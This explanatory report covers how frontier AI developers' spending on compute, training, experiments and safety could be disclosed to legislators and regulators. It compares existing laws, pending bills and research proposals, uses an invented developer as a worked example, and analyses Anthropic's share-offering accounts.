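# Disclosure of frontier AI development costs to legislators and regulators

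## What frontier AI development costs are and who might oversee them

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their development costs are what they spend on the chips, data centres, electricity, staff and data used to produce those models, and on the experiments and tests around each round of training. Cost disclosure means a developer reporting this spending, in some agreed form, to an outside body with the legal power to demand it. This oversight body may be a legislature, its audit office, a regulator or a securities authority.

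Spending on frontier AI development has grown very fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute (computing power) and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *The finances of AI*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks the industry's spending. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026. Totals like these become public fairly often, but usually without a breakdown of spending on experiments, training, safety work and serving customers.

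### What the money pays for

Work on a model starts with data. Developers collect publicly available material, obtain more from third parties and use what their users provide, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress. They also generate synthetic data, which is text generated by an existing model and used to train a new one.

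Experiments come next. Researchers train models at various sizes to find out which ideas work before they commit to a large run, and they train some models that the company never releases. The final training run follows, and this single run produces the base model behind a product. People who quote "the cost of a model" often mean this run alone, which is a small part of the total. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments, training and other development work, as opposed to serving customers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The sample is only three companies and the estimates have wide error bars, though the companies differ considerably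 in size, country and business model.

Developers then fine-tune the base model, training it further on examples of good answers or by trial and reward until it follows instructions. Denain and Wu count this step as part of the final run, so their percentages would be even lower under the narrower definition. Before and after fine-tuning, staff and outside specialists test for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, while safety researchers work on ways to reduce the risks these tests reveal.

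Developers run trained models, a process called inference, both for customers and for their own work. About 30,000 AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. People, or more often other models, have to monitor these systems. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI estimated monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads.

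In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide compute in much the same way. They expect that developers already track compute closely to manage costs and plan infrastructure. They think sorting each use into a category is harder, and companies that sort differently will publish figures that aren't comparable.

An invented developer, Calder, makes the problem concrete. In one year it spends these amounts, in billions of dollars:

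| Activity | Compute | Staff, data and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Experiments and unreleased models | 4.3 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| Final training run | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Testing and safety research | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Internal use of its own models | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| **All research and development** | **7.0** | **2.3** | **9.3** |
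| Serving customers | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Monitoring models in use | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Everything** | **10.0** | **2.7** | **12.7** |

Calder could truthfully put the cost of its new model at $0.8 billion or at $9.3 billion, depending on the programme boundary, the rule for which activities and what period count as part of the project. Government cost estimators start from a work breakdown structure, a list that divides a programme into parts so that each cost appears once. The table is a crude example of one.

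The same problem affects the safety share, which is safety spending divided by a stated total. Calder's $0.4 billion of compute for testing and safety research is 5.7% of its research compute and 4% of all its compute. If monitoring also counts as safety spending, the second figure rises to 7%. Some safety work also makes a model more capable, an effect known as capability spillover, and a developer has to decide whether to count that work as safety or capability. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic reported that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety in a sample week in July, and it counted work that served both purposes equally as capability work.

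### Operations, money and time

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), while compute spending is the money spent on chips for any use. Suppose that Calder's final run performs about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and takes 400 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). The run costs $800 million at $2 per chip-hour and $1.2 billion at $3, but it produces the same model. The number of operations per dollar also depends on how the chips are used. Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug, so $1 billion of experiments probably contains fewer operations than $1 billion of final training.

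Capital spending pays for things that last for years, while a yearly expense pays for what the company uses up in the year. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. To combine the two kinds of spending, accountants spread the price of a purchase over the periods in which the company uses it, and the amount charged to each period is the amortised cost. If Calder buys $4 billion of chips in January and expects them to last four years, its $10 billion of compute spending for the year includes $1 billion for those chips, even though it has paid the full $4 billion.

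Much of the industry rents its computing infrastructure. Anthropic's costs, for example, include cloud fees, rent for data-centre capacity, equipment leases and energy bills, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A developer that rents everything reports large yearly expenses and little capital spending, while the company it rents from reports the reverse. Two companies with identical chips can therefore publish very different accounts. Staff are also a large cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put research staff, including their equity, at 29–49% of the amortised cost of developing the models it studied most closely, compared with 47–64% for hardware and 2–6% for energy. These figures predate the latest rise in spending on chips.

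A budget shows what a company plans to spend, which can differ from what it actually pays. Calder's board approved $9 billion for compute, and the experiments ran $1 billion over. An overseer who sees the budget learns the company's plans while there is still time to respond, but those plans can change. Auditors can check actual costs against invoices, but by then the model may already be on sale. Long contracts fall between the two because they commit a company to future spending. Anthropic has promised Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

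Finally, a company can report to an authority confidentially. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic gave the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a confidential draft of its share-offering document (Anthropic, 2026). The public version followed on October 26, so the SEC could examine the accounts almost five months before competitors and voters could. Anthropic still blacked out one total for its computing commitments in the public version, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

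Developers have good reason for this caution, because a detailed breakdown of compute would show rivals how much a company has and how productively its researchers use it. Chan and colleagues therefore rate the data as highly sensitive and advise governments to build confidential reporting systems, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes regular reports that outside auditors would verify, and likewise treats publication as desirable but less necessary than verification.

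### Where the idea comes from

The oldest model is the oversight of large public programmes such as weapons and spacecraft. These programmes prepare a life-cycle cost estimate, which covers every cost from first concept to disposal, whoever pays. GAO's *Types of Cost Estimates* also describes the independent cost estimate, in which a team outside the programme's chain of command uses the same technical information to test whether the programme's own estimate is reasonable. The second estimate exists because the people who run a programme benefit if it looks affordable.

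Securities law requires a company that wants to sell shares to the public to first publish a description of its finances and risks, so that buyers can judge the price. Nobody designed these rules with AI safety in mind, but they have produced some of the best cost data on frontier AI. Denain and Wu could make their estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai only because both companies had just listed in Hong Kong.

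AI law has added its own thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used a training cost of $100 million as part of its threshold. Calder's run would exceed both figures. Rules like these give a developer's cost and compute figures legal consequences, so authorities have a reason to ask how the developer calculated them.

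### Who would ask, and for what

A legislature writes the rules and can question almost anyone on almost any subject. Its interest in development costs has so far centred on whether safety work keeps up with the rest of development. In a 2024 letter, US senators asked OpenAI whether it still planned to honour a public commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). For Calder, the same commitment would mean spending $2 billion a year if it covered all compute, or $1.4 billion if it covered only research compute, compared with the $0.4 billion it spends now. A subpoena, which is a binding order to testify or hand over documents, is harder to ignore than a letter, and Democrats, who take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, have promised to issue many. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists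 AI companies among the subjects that incoming committee chairs say they will investigate.

An audit office works for the legislature and tracks public spending, which for AI mostly means purchases. Biometric Update reported that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found federal agencies are often unsure what AI will cost them. Army officials cited proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year for one system, and officials on another project warned that agencies underestimate the cost of the infrastructure that keeps AI running. An auditor judging whether such a fee is fair would want to know what the vendor spends to serve the customer. The cost of the vendor's experiments matters less, unless the fee is meant to recover it. GAO can also study an industry at Congress's request without auditing any company's books. It did so in 2024 and noted that developers do not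 make the details of their training data fully public.

Cost and training compute can help an AI regulator make a first decision about whom to regulate, since a developer knows both roughly before anyone can test the finished model. The regulator may also want to know how fast development is moving. It can learn little about this from a single training run, so it would look at how much of a company's compute goes to research and how that changes each quarter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that outsiders should be able to follow, along with the share of research that AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents.

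A securities authority protects investors, so it would care whether Calder can pay for the chips it has ordered and whether some of its debt is recorded in another company's accounts. Calder's $0.4 billion of safety compute would matter to it only if it affected the value of the shares. Faisal (2026), in *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals*, reported that four US senators introduced a bill on November 19, 2026 that would have the SEC write disclosure rules on AI spending and financing.

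### Public money and private money

A public programme spends appropriated money, which a legislature has voted for a stated purpose. The agency must account for it because the money belongs to the public. An auditor can compare the programme's cost with its approved plan and call any excess an overrun. If the legislature is dissatisfied, it can vote less money the following year.

Little of this carries over to frontier AI, because private investors and lenders fund most of it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the largest developers plan infrastructure worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond their current profits. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times, and in one arrangement a separate company raised $35 billion of debt to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. If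 Calder overspends on experiments by $1 billion, its shareholders bear the loss. No legislature approved the plan or can cut its funding. A legislature can order Calder to hand over documents or pass a law that restricts what Calder does, but for either it needs a reason other than ownership of the money.

Legislators and regulators can have several reasons to ask about development costs, and each justifies different questions. Investor protection applies to companies that sell securities, and covers facts that matter to the price. Government purchases justify questions about the contracts concerned. Costs that fall on other people can also justify questions. IBTimes UK reported that in June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, amid growing concern over who pays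 for the new grid capacity. That concern would support questions about Calder's electricity but hardly about its safety research.

The broadest ground for disclosure is the risk that a model may pose to people who neither own shares in the developer nor buy from it. Probably only this ground would let an overseer ask about experiments, or the share of resources that goes to safety, at a company with no listed shares and no government contracts. Developers can object that the danger depends on what a model can do, which testing measures more directly than the accounts do. This objection is a good one for a finished model but weaker for a model still in development, when there may be nothing to test yet and the division of chips and money is one of the few things an outsider could measure.

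## What developers must report now and what has been proposed

AI safety laws require developers to tell authorities much about how they manage risk but almost nothing about what they spend. A developer that sells a model in the European Union must document how much computation and energy its training took. California requires safety plans and incident reports. Neither requires developers to report their spending, nor do most of the bills before the US Congress, although several of those bills use a company's spending to determine whether it is covered.

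### Duties in force, and one that lapsed

| Rule | Dollars, compute or energy | Who reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Training compute and energy | Developers of general-purpose models | AI Office, national authorities | On request |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | No figure, but "adequate" resources | Signatories with the most powerful models | AI Office | With new models and after serious incidents |
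| California, SB 53 | None | Developers of the most powerful models | The public, Office of Emergency Services | With new models, after incidents, and quarterly for the largest companies |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | Much the same companies | State authorities | From January 2027 |
| US rule under Executive Order 14110 | Compute, including planned training | Developers and owners of large chip clusters | Commerce Department | Quarterly, but the rule never took effect |

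The EU comes closest to requiring a cost report. Annex XI of the AI Act lists what a developer must include in a model's technical documentation, including the number of operations used in training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The developer must keep the documentation current and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

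An official could use such a file to estimate the cost of the final training run. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice, and the code's standard documentation form has a field for training time in hardware days (one chip working for one day). Calder's final run took 400 million chip-hours, or about 16.7 million chip-days. At $48 per chip-day, or $2 per hour, that comes to $800 million. The official would have to guess the price, and a large customer probably pays less than the advertised rate, but the estimate would be roughly the right size. The official would learn much less about Calder's $4.3 billion of experiments, because each file describes one model and Calder never released many of the models it trained along the way. EU guidance specifies which computation around a run to count.

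If a developer doesn't know how much energy a model consumed, Annex XI lets it estimate the amount from the computing resources used. An official can't use that estimate to check the compute figure, because it is derived from the compute figure.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that the code's safety chapter requires signatories to fund their risk management teams appropriately and to give the people who evaluate a model enough compute, staff and engineering support. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The code also recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days of access before release. The code doesn't define how much support is enough, but the Commission has been able to enforce these standards since August 2026, and it could hardly decide whether Calder's evaluators had adequate compute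 without finding out how much they had. The Act lets it request any further information it needs to judge compliance, so the EU could probably obtain developers' testing budgets today by asking one company at a time. Meta declined to sign the code and has to prove its compliance in some other way. According to the guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, such companies may receive more requests for information.

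California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and controlling catastrophic risks. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of these filings has to include figures for spending, computing operations or energy use. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

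One of them would be a convenient place for such figures, though. Every three months, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models. Calder spends $0.4 billion a year on internal use, and the danger from a system that does a company's research presumably depends in part on how much of that research it does. The law lets Calder describe the risk without disclosing the scale of its internal use. A legislature that wanted compute figures could require them in this summary, which developers already have to file.

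New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen write that it differs from the California law mainly in requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to write more detailed frameworks. An earlier version used the cost of training compute to decide which developers it covered. The final version uses revenue, as California does, so companies no longer need to calculate their training costs even to determine whether the law covers them.

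The United States nearly had a national reporting system for compute. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of very large models and from anyone who acquired a very large cluster of chips, including the cluster's location and total computing power. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have had to report each quarter any large training run or cluster purchase they planned for the next six months, and then answer the bureau's questions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the revocation as part of a sharp shift from managing AI's risks to winning a race with China, in which burdensome regulation was one of the obstacles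 to remove.

The Commerce rule would not have produced dollar figures, but it would have covered planned training runs, while the other duties in the table mostly concern models and incidents that already exist. Calder would have had to declare its final run up to six months before it began, when an official could still ask how Calder planned to test the resulting model.

### The federal proposals of 2026

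The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals more directly with development spending than any other bill now in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it after an earlier and much broader discussion draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with state laws. The bill defines "AI-related development expenditures" as all costs a company pays or incurs to develop, train, fine-tune, modify, secure or evaluate AI, whether it records them as a yearly expense or spreads them over several years.

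Calder's research and development cost $9.3 billion by ordinary accounting, which charges only $1 billion of the $4 billion it paid for chips to the current year. The bill would count the whole purchase in the year Calder made it. If 70% of the new chips' computing goes to research, as with the rest of Calder's compute, the total rises by 70% of the remaining $3 billion, or $2.1 billion, to $11.4 billion.

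Every month, Calder would need to calculate its spending over the previous three years, because the bill applies stricter duties to companies that have spent more. But it wouldn't have to report the total to anyone. The yearly disclosure statement covers the company's names and addresses, its main owners and its contact people. The other duties listed in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) concern safety frameworks, audits, incidents and reports on new models. So the government would have to trust each developer's calculation of which duties apply to it, or request the accounts after a dispute had begun. Adding the total to the yearly statement would take one more line in the bill and cost developers almost nothing, because they would already have the number.

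Some cost information might reach the government indirectly. The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator, called an independent verification organisation, to assess their governance and risk monitoring at least every six months. Developers would have to give the evaluator whatever records are reasonably necessary. An evaluator who thought Calder monitored its models too thinly could ask what it spends on monitoring, and Calder would struggle to refuse. The evaluator's report would have to describe its methods, any weaknesses and the corrections it recommends, but the evaluator would largely decide whether to include a budget figure.

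LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unless it passes first, it will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. Trahan is already rewriting it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement. To follow that process, a regulator would need to know how much compute a developer gives to its own AI agents. The rewrite is therefore a better opportunity to require compute reporting than anything in the July text.

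The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage, and its three sponsors were still inviting suggestions for the text in November. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency from developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) adds that the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. That limit seems hard to administer without regular data on research compute. According to Transformer, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service recorded on December 3, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Published descriptions of the two bills focus on evaluations and powers to stop a dangerous model. They don't describe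 a budget or cost report, though an approval procedure could easily include one because the developer has to submit a file anyway.

Other proposals emphasize different information. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would require developers to disclose how they build, train and deploy models. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026) justifies the bill mainly on the grounds that the public lacks information about training data and testing. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January, published a framework in October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, developers would disclose material safety and security risks and report serious incidents under it.

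Like the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft bill would have companies calculate their research spending to find out whether the law applies, but wouldn't require them to report it. The bill builds on an earlier Anthropic framework that would cover a developer of very large models once its yearly AI revenue passes $500 million or its yearly AI research spending passes $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the developer's duties as testing, safety plans, public reports on new models, whistleblower protection, incident reports and outside evaluation, with no mention of a spending report.

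The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed in September 2026, is weaker than any of these bills because it is voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia as signatories, and says the accord relies largely on voluntary steps such as internal and external safety audits. These auditors may look at a company's budgets if it agrees, but nobody outside the company could require it to agree.

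### Proposals for disclosing costs and compute

Researchers have been more willing than legislators to ask for spending figures. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes that developers disclose their quarterly compute spending, divided into pre-training, mid-training, post-training, safety work and inference. Pre-training produces the base model, and mid-training and post-training adapt it to particular tasks and to its users.

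Their intended readers are mainly insurers, investors, auditors and corporate customers. An insurer who can't tell a careful developer from a careless one has to charge both the same premium, and a standard set of figures would let it charge the careless one more. This depends on the figures being comparable. Tomei and colleagues point to ESG funds, which invest by environmental, social and governance criteria. Companies reported on these criteria using inconsistent measures, and critics complained that this encouraged them to look good more than to improve. A safety figure without a common definition would probably have the same problem.

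The five categories fit Calder badly. Its largest cost, the $4.3 billion of compute for experiments and unreleased models, has no category. Calder could put it under pre-training, which would then come to $5.1 billion, or leave it out and report $0.8 billion. Generating synthetic data, running internal agents and monitoring customers' use are all technically inference, so the inference total could be anywhere from $2.7 billion to $3.9 billion. The safety category also overlaps with post-training, which the paper describes as including audits and attempts to break the model's safeguards. Two companies' reports would not be comparable without a sixth category for experiments and rules for handling the overlaps.

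Tomei and colleagues answer the trade-secret objection by comparing AI developers to drug companies. Large drug companies such as Merck, Novartis and Roche publish their research spending, which runs from 27% to 50% of revenue, along with their trial methods and timetables, and investors still fund them. The comparison supports disclosing total costs but is less convincing for the breakdown, because a patent protects a drug after its formula becomes public, while an AI developer's best training methods are often protected only by secrecy. A rival who learned that Calder had doubled its fine-tuning budget would have a useful hint about what works.

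A quarter may also be too long. If Calder started a 100-day training run on the first day of a quarter and filed its report 45 days after the quarter ended, an official would first read about the run on about day 135, five weeks after it ended.

For this reason some people want developers to publish an audited total of their compute spending every day, split between training and inference. They fear that the first company to build a system that matches people at most tasks would use all its compute to extend its lead and try to keep that secret. Daily figures would let rivals and the public notice a sudden rise. Supporters also argue that everyone can agree on what a dollar of compute is, whereas "risk" is a matter of judgement, and that an auditor would find a false chip bill more easily than a hidden danger inside a model. Both arguments seem right, though limited.

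Daily spending is a poor signal of how a developer uses its chips. Calder spends about $27 million a day on compute, mostly on chips it owns or has reserved, which cost the same whether they serve customers, train a secret model or stand idle. If Calder moved half of them to a new training run overnight, its daily spending would barely change. The breakdown by use would change, but that is the easiest part for an executive to disguise, by describing research as product work. Chip-hours by use, taken from the software that assigns jobs to chips, would reveal the shift much better than dollars. The idea's supporters also want severe penalties for executives, which would deter crude lies but do less about borderline labels.

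The scheme relies on competitors watching one another, but a company that sees a rival speed up may speed up too. A confidential daily feed to a regulator would avoid this risk of publication, but it would also shut out competitors, who are probably the most expert and motivated readers.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) note that laws that use cost or compute to decide who is covered give developers a reason to report low numbers. One of their seven principles is therefore that a developer should produce an itemised, auditable report that justifies each estimate and omission. They compare this to the filings that companies already make to financial regulators. Officials can spot mistakes in such filings, and staff tend to take more care when they know that someone may check their work.

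An itemised report is useful mostly for its explanations. Suppose Calder paid to use another company's model to generate some of its training data. It knows the price but cannot know how many operations the other company's chips performed. Under Casper and colleagues' rules, it may estimate the number from the market price of compute, as long as the report explains how. If it downloaded a free dataset from the web, it may leave out whatever the dataset cost to make. Casper and colleagues suggest an exception for a developer's own recent releases, for example those from the six months before the project began. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model, continue developing it, and report the earlier work as costing nothing.

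A developer may also leave out work that only reduces risks to society, so that the law doesn't punish it for being careful. Calder would want to exclude its $0.4 billion of compute for testing and safety research, but it would have to show that none of this work made its models more capable, which would be difficult for much of it. The exemption and public pressure for a high safety share both give companies a reason to label doubtful work as safety, so an auditor should check this category most closely.

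Casper and colleagues define development more narrowly than a budget committee would, excluding staff costs, day-to-day operations and hardware purchases. Calder's compute for data, experiments, the final run, fine-tuning and testing costs $6.6 billion, or $6.2 billion if it gets the safety exemption, while its full research and development bill is $9.3 billion. The lower figures may well suit a law that uses cost as a rough indicator of a model's power. A legislator who wants to know what the programme costs would also need to count staff costs.

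They also concede that some cases will stay unclear. If Calder's researchers discover a better training method and use it in three later models, no rule determines how much of the research cost belongs to each. An itemised report can't settle this, but it makes the company record its choice, so an overseer can at least check whether the company made the same choice the following year.

### What a report could contain

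A legislature or regulator could choose from a combined list of the proposals. Three of Calder's entries below are new: it plans to spend $15 billion on compute next year, has already signed contracts for $12 billion of that, and paid outside evaluators $15 million this year.

| Item | Calder's entry | Effort to produce | Who has asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past spending | $12.7 billion, of which $9.3 billion is research and development | Low for the total, higher for the split | Casper and colleagues, without staff costs |
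| Forward budget | $15 billion of compute next year | Low | None of the proposals above, though the lapsed US rule covered planned training |
| Purchase commitments | $12 billion of next year's compute | Low to moderate | Four senators, for public companies; the lapsed US rule, for chip clusters |
| Compute by use | $4.3 billion for experiments, $0.8 billion for the final run, and so on | Moderate | Tomei and colleagues, Lifland, Anthropic |
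| Testing costs | Part of the $0.6 billion for testing and safety research | High | Tomei and colleagues, within "safety work" |
| Payments to outside evaluators | $15 million | Low | The FRONTIER Act, from the evaluators |

Past spending is the natural item to report first because companies already keep accounts. An overseer would learn how large a programme is and how fast it is growing, and could check whether a developer has correctly judged which laws apply to it. The total alone wouldn't reveal much about risk, since a company can spend an extra billion dollars on a dangerous experiment or on serving more customers. Dividing the total by activity takes more work, mainly because research and serving customers use the same chips, buildings and engineers. If a regulator published a fixed list of activities and a rule for dividing shared costs, each company wouldn't have to invent its own.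 The regulator would also need to state whether the cost of chips is counted when the company buys them or gradually as it uses them up, a choice that changed Calder's research total by $2.1 billion.

A forward budget is much more useful for prevention. From Calder's $15 billion plan, an official would learn that compute is about to grow by half, and could ask whether testing will grow with it. The plan is easy to produce because the company's board has already approved it, but disclosing it is harder for a company to accept than almost any other item, because competitors could learn what is coming. Plans also change. Calder overspent its last compute budget by $1 billion, and if a regulator treated every departure as a broken promise, companies would soon pad their budgets heavily. A better rule would require the plan, then the actual spending, and a short explanation of any large difference.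 It's a little surprising that none of the proposals above includes a budget in dollars. The Commerce Department's abandoned rule came closest, since it would have required notice of planned training runs. That notice may be more useful to a safety regulator than the budget, because it concerns a particular model.

Purchase commitments show how much of a plan a company can still change. Calder has contracts for 80% of next year's compute. If a regulator told it to slow down, the company could save at most $3 billion of its planned compute spending and would have to pay for the rest even if it didn't use the compute. An overseer who knows this can expect resistance, and can see that the best time to raise a concern is before the next round of contracts. Collecting the totals is fairly simple for a company with a few large suppliers, but the terms cause difficulties: some contracts allow cancellation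 for a fee, some let the company sell capacity to others, and some depend on data centres not yet built. The four senators' bill on SEC disclosure rules would go some way towards requiring disclosure of these commitments, but only at public companies and for the benefit of shareholders.

Of the proposed disclosures, compute broken down by use has the most support. Quarterly figures would show an overseer whether a developer was moving chips from serving customers to research, or from experiments run by people to experiments run by AI agents. These shifts may be the earliest sign to outsiders that development is speeding up. Developers probably have most of the data already, as Chan and colleagues expect, and the remaining work is to agree on categories and apply them to millions of computing jobs. Calder should report both dollars, which connect the figures to its accounts, and chip-hours,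 which don't change when it negotiates a discount. Anthropic's support for the measure suggests that at least one developer considers it workable.

Testing costs are harder to isolate, because the same test often serves two purposes. When Calder measures how well a model writes software, it learns both whether customers will like the model and whether it could help a hacker. Staff time is even harder to divide, because engineers rarely record which hours they spent on danger and which on quality. Overseers want to know whether a developer devotes enough time and compute to looking for dangerous abilities, and a drop in testing costs during a year of rapid growth would be a good reason to ask questions. But judging a company by its spending alone would penalize efficient testing. An official would do better to ask for the cost of a named set of tests on a named model, along with the results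 and the number of days the tests took. The EU code's demand for adequate resources and its twenty-business-day provision already give officials a reason to request this.

Payments to outside evaluators are small, and Calder's finance department could list them in an afternoon, but they matter because an evaluator who depends on one customer may hesitate to criticise it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may pay its compliance auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result. Anthropic's draft would set the same condition for evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator paid a flat fee may still hope to be hired again. The FRONTIER Act therefore requires the Commerce Department to write rules under which licensed evaluators report where their funding comes from, and requires the head of GAO to report to Congress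 each year on whether they are independent of the industry. Collecting the information from evaluators makes sense because Calder's $15 million is about 0.1% of its own spending but could be half the income of the firm that receives it.

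## What company accounts show about AI spending

The most detailed public figures on a frontier developer's spending are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its share-offering document. The company amended the October 26 version on November 2, 10 and 17, and its shares began trading on November 19. The SEC reviews such filings, but the cover carries a standard warning that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate, and that telling buyers otherwise is a crime.

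### Anthropic's expense lines

Anthropic reports most of its operating costs under cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Cost of revenue covers running the company's Claude models for paying customers. Research and development covers training, research into new models and the company's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the cut that cloud platforms and other resellers take. All three categories include some compute spending, so Anthropic also reports a total for compute and infrastructure across them.

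| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.29 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.38 |
| Research and development | about 9.7 |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | 3.17 |
| Other operating costs | about 1.7 |
| Operating loss | 0.69 |
| Compute and infrastructure, already included in the costs above | 8.95 |

The sales figure comes from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). The research figure follows from a calculation in *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), published by the finance newsletter OnlyCFO. Anthropic keeps about 85% of its revenue after paying to serve customers. If half of its research and development spending also counted as a serving cost, it would keep about 55.5%. Half of that spending must therefore equal about 30% of revenue, or $4.9 billion.

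The net loss for the same six months was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from notes that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rises, the notes become more valuable, and the company has to record the increase as a loss even though it isn't a cost of developing AI.

The compute total, $8.95 billion, is much more useful. Compute for paying customers can't have cost more than the whole cost of revenue, $2.38 billion, so at least $6.57 billion, or 73%, went to other uses. The true share is probably a little higher, because cost of revenue may include items such as customer support. A year earlier, the share was at least 56%. Between the two half-years, compute spending rose by $6.6 billion and cost of revenue by $1.4 billion, so roughly four-fifths of the growth in compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

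Not all of that 73% is research. Some of it pays for free use of Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates at no more than $640 million. This leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the compute bill, for training, research (including safety research) and internal use together. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), but the accounts don't separate internal use that improves the next model from internal use that, for example, fixes the billing system.

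The same subtraction works fairly well for Calder. If Calder published accounts like these, a reader could subtract its $3.0 billion cost of revenue from its $10 billion of compute and conclude that at least 70% of the compute fell outside the cost of revenue. The true figure is 73%, because $0.3 billion of the cost of revenue is staff and other costs. But the accounts would not show that experiments used $4.3 billion of compute, or that testing and safety research used $0.4 billion.

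### One pool of compute

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that compute among training, research and customers. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) says the company's own software spreads jobs across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that the company assigns capacity where it is most productive. The same chip could therefore serve customers in the afternoon and run an experiment that night, so inspecting a data centre wouldn't show how many chips are used for research.

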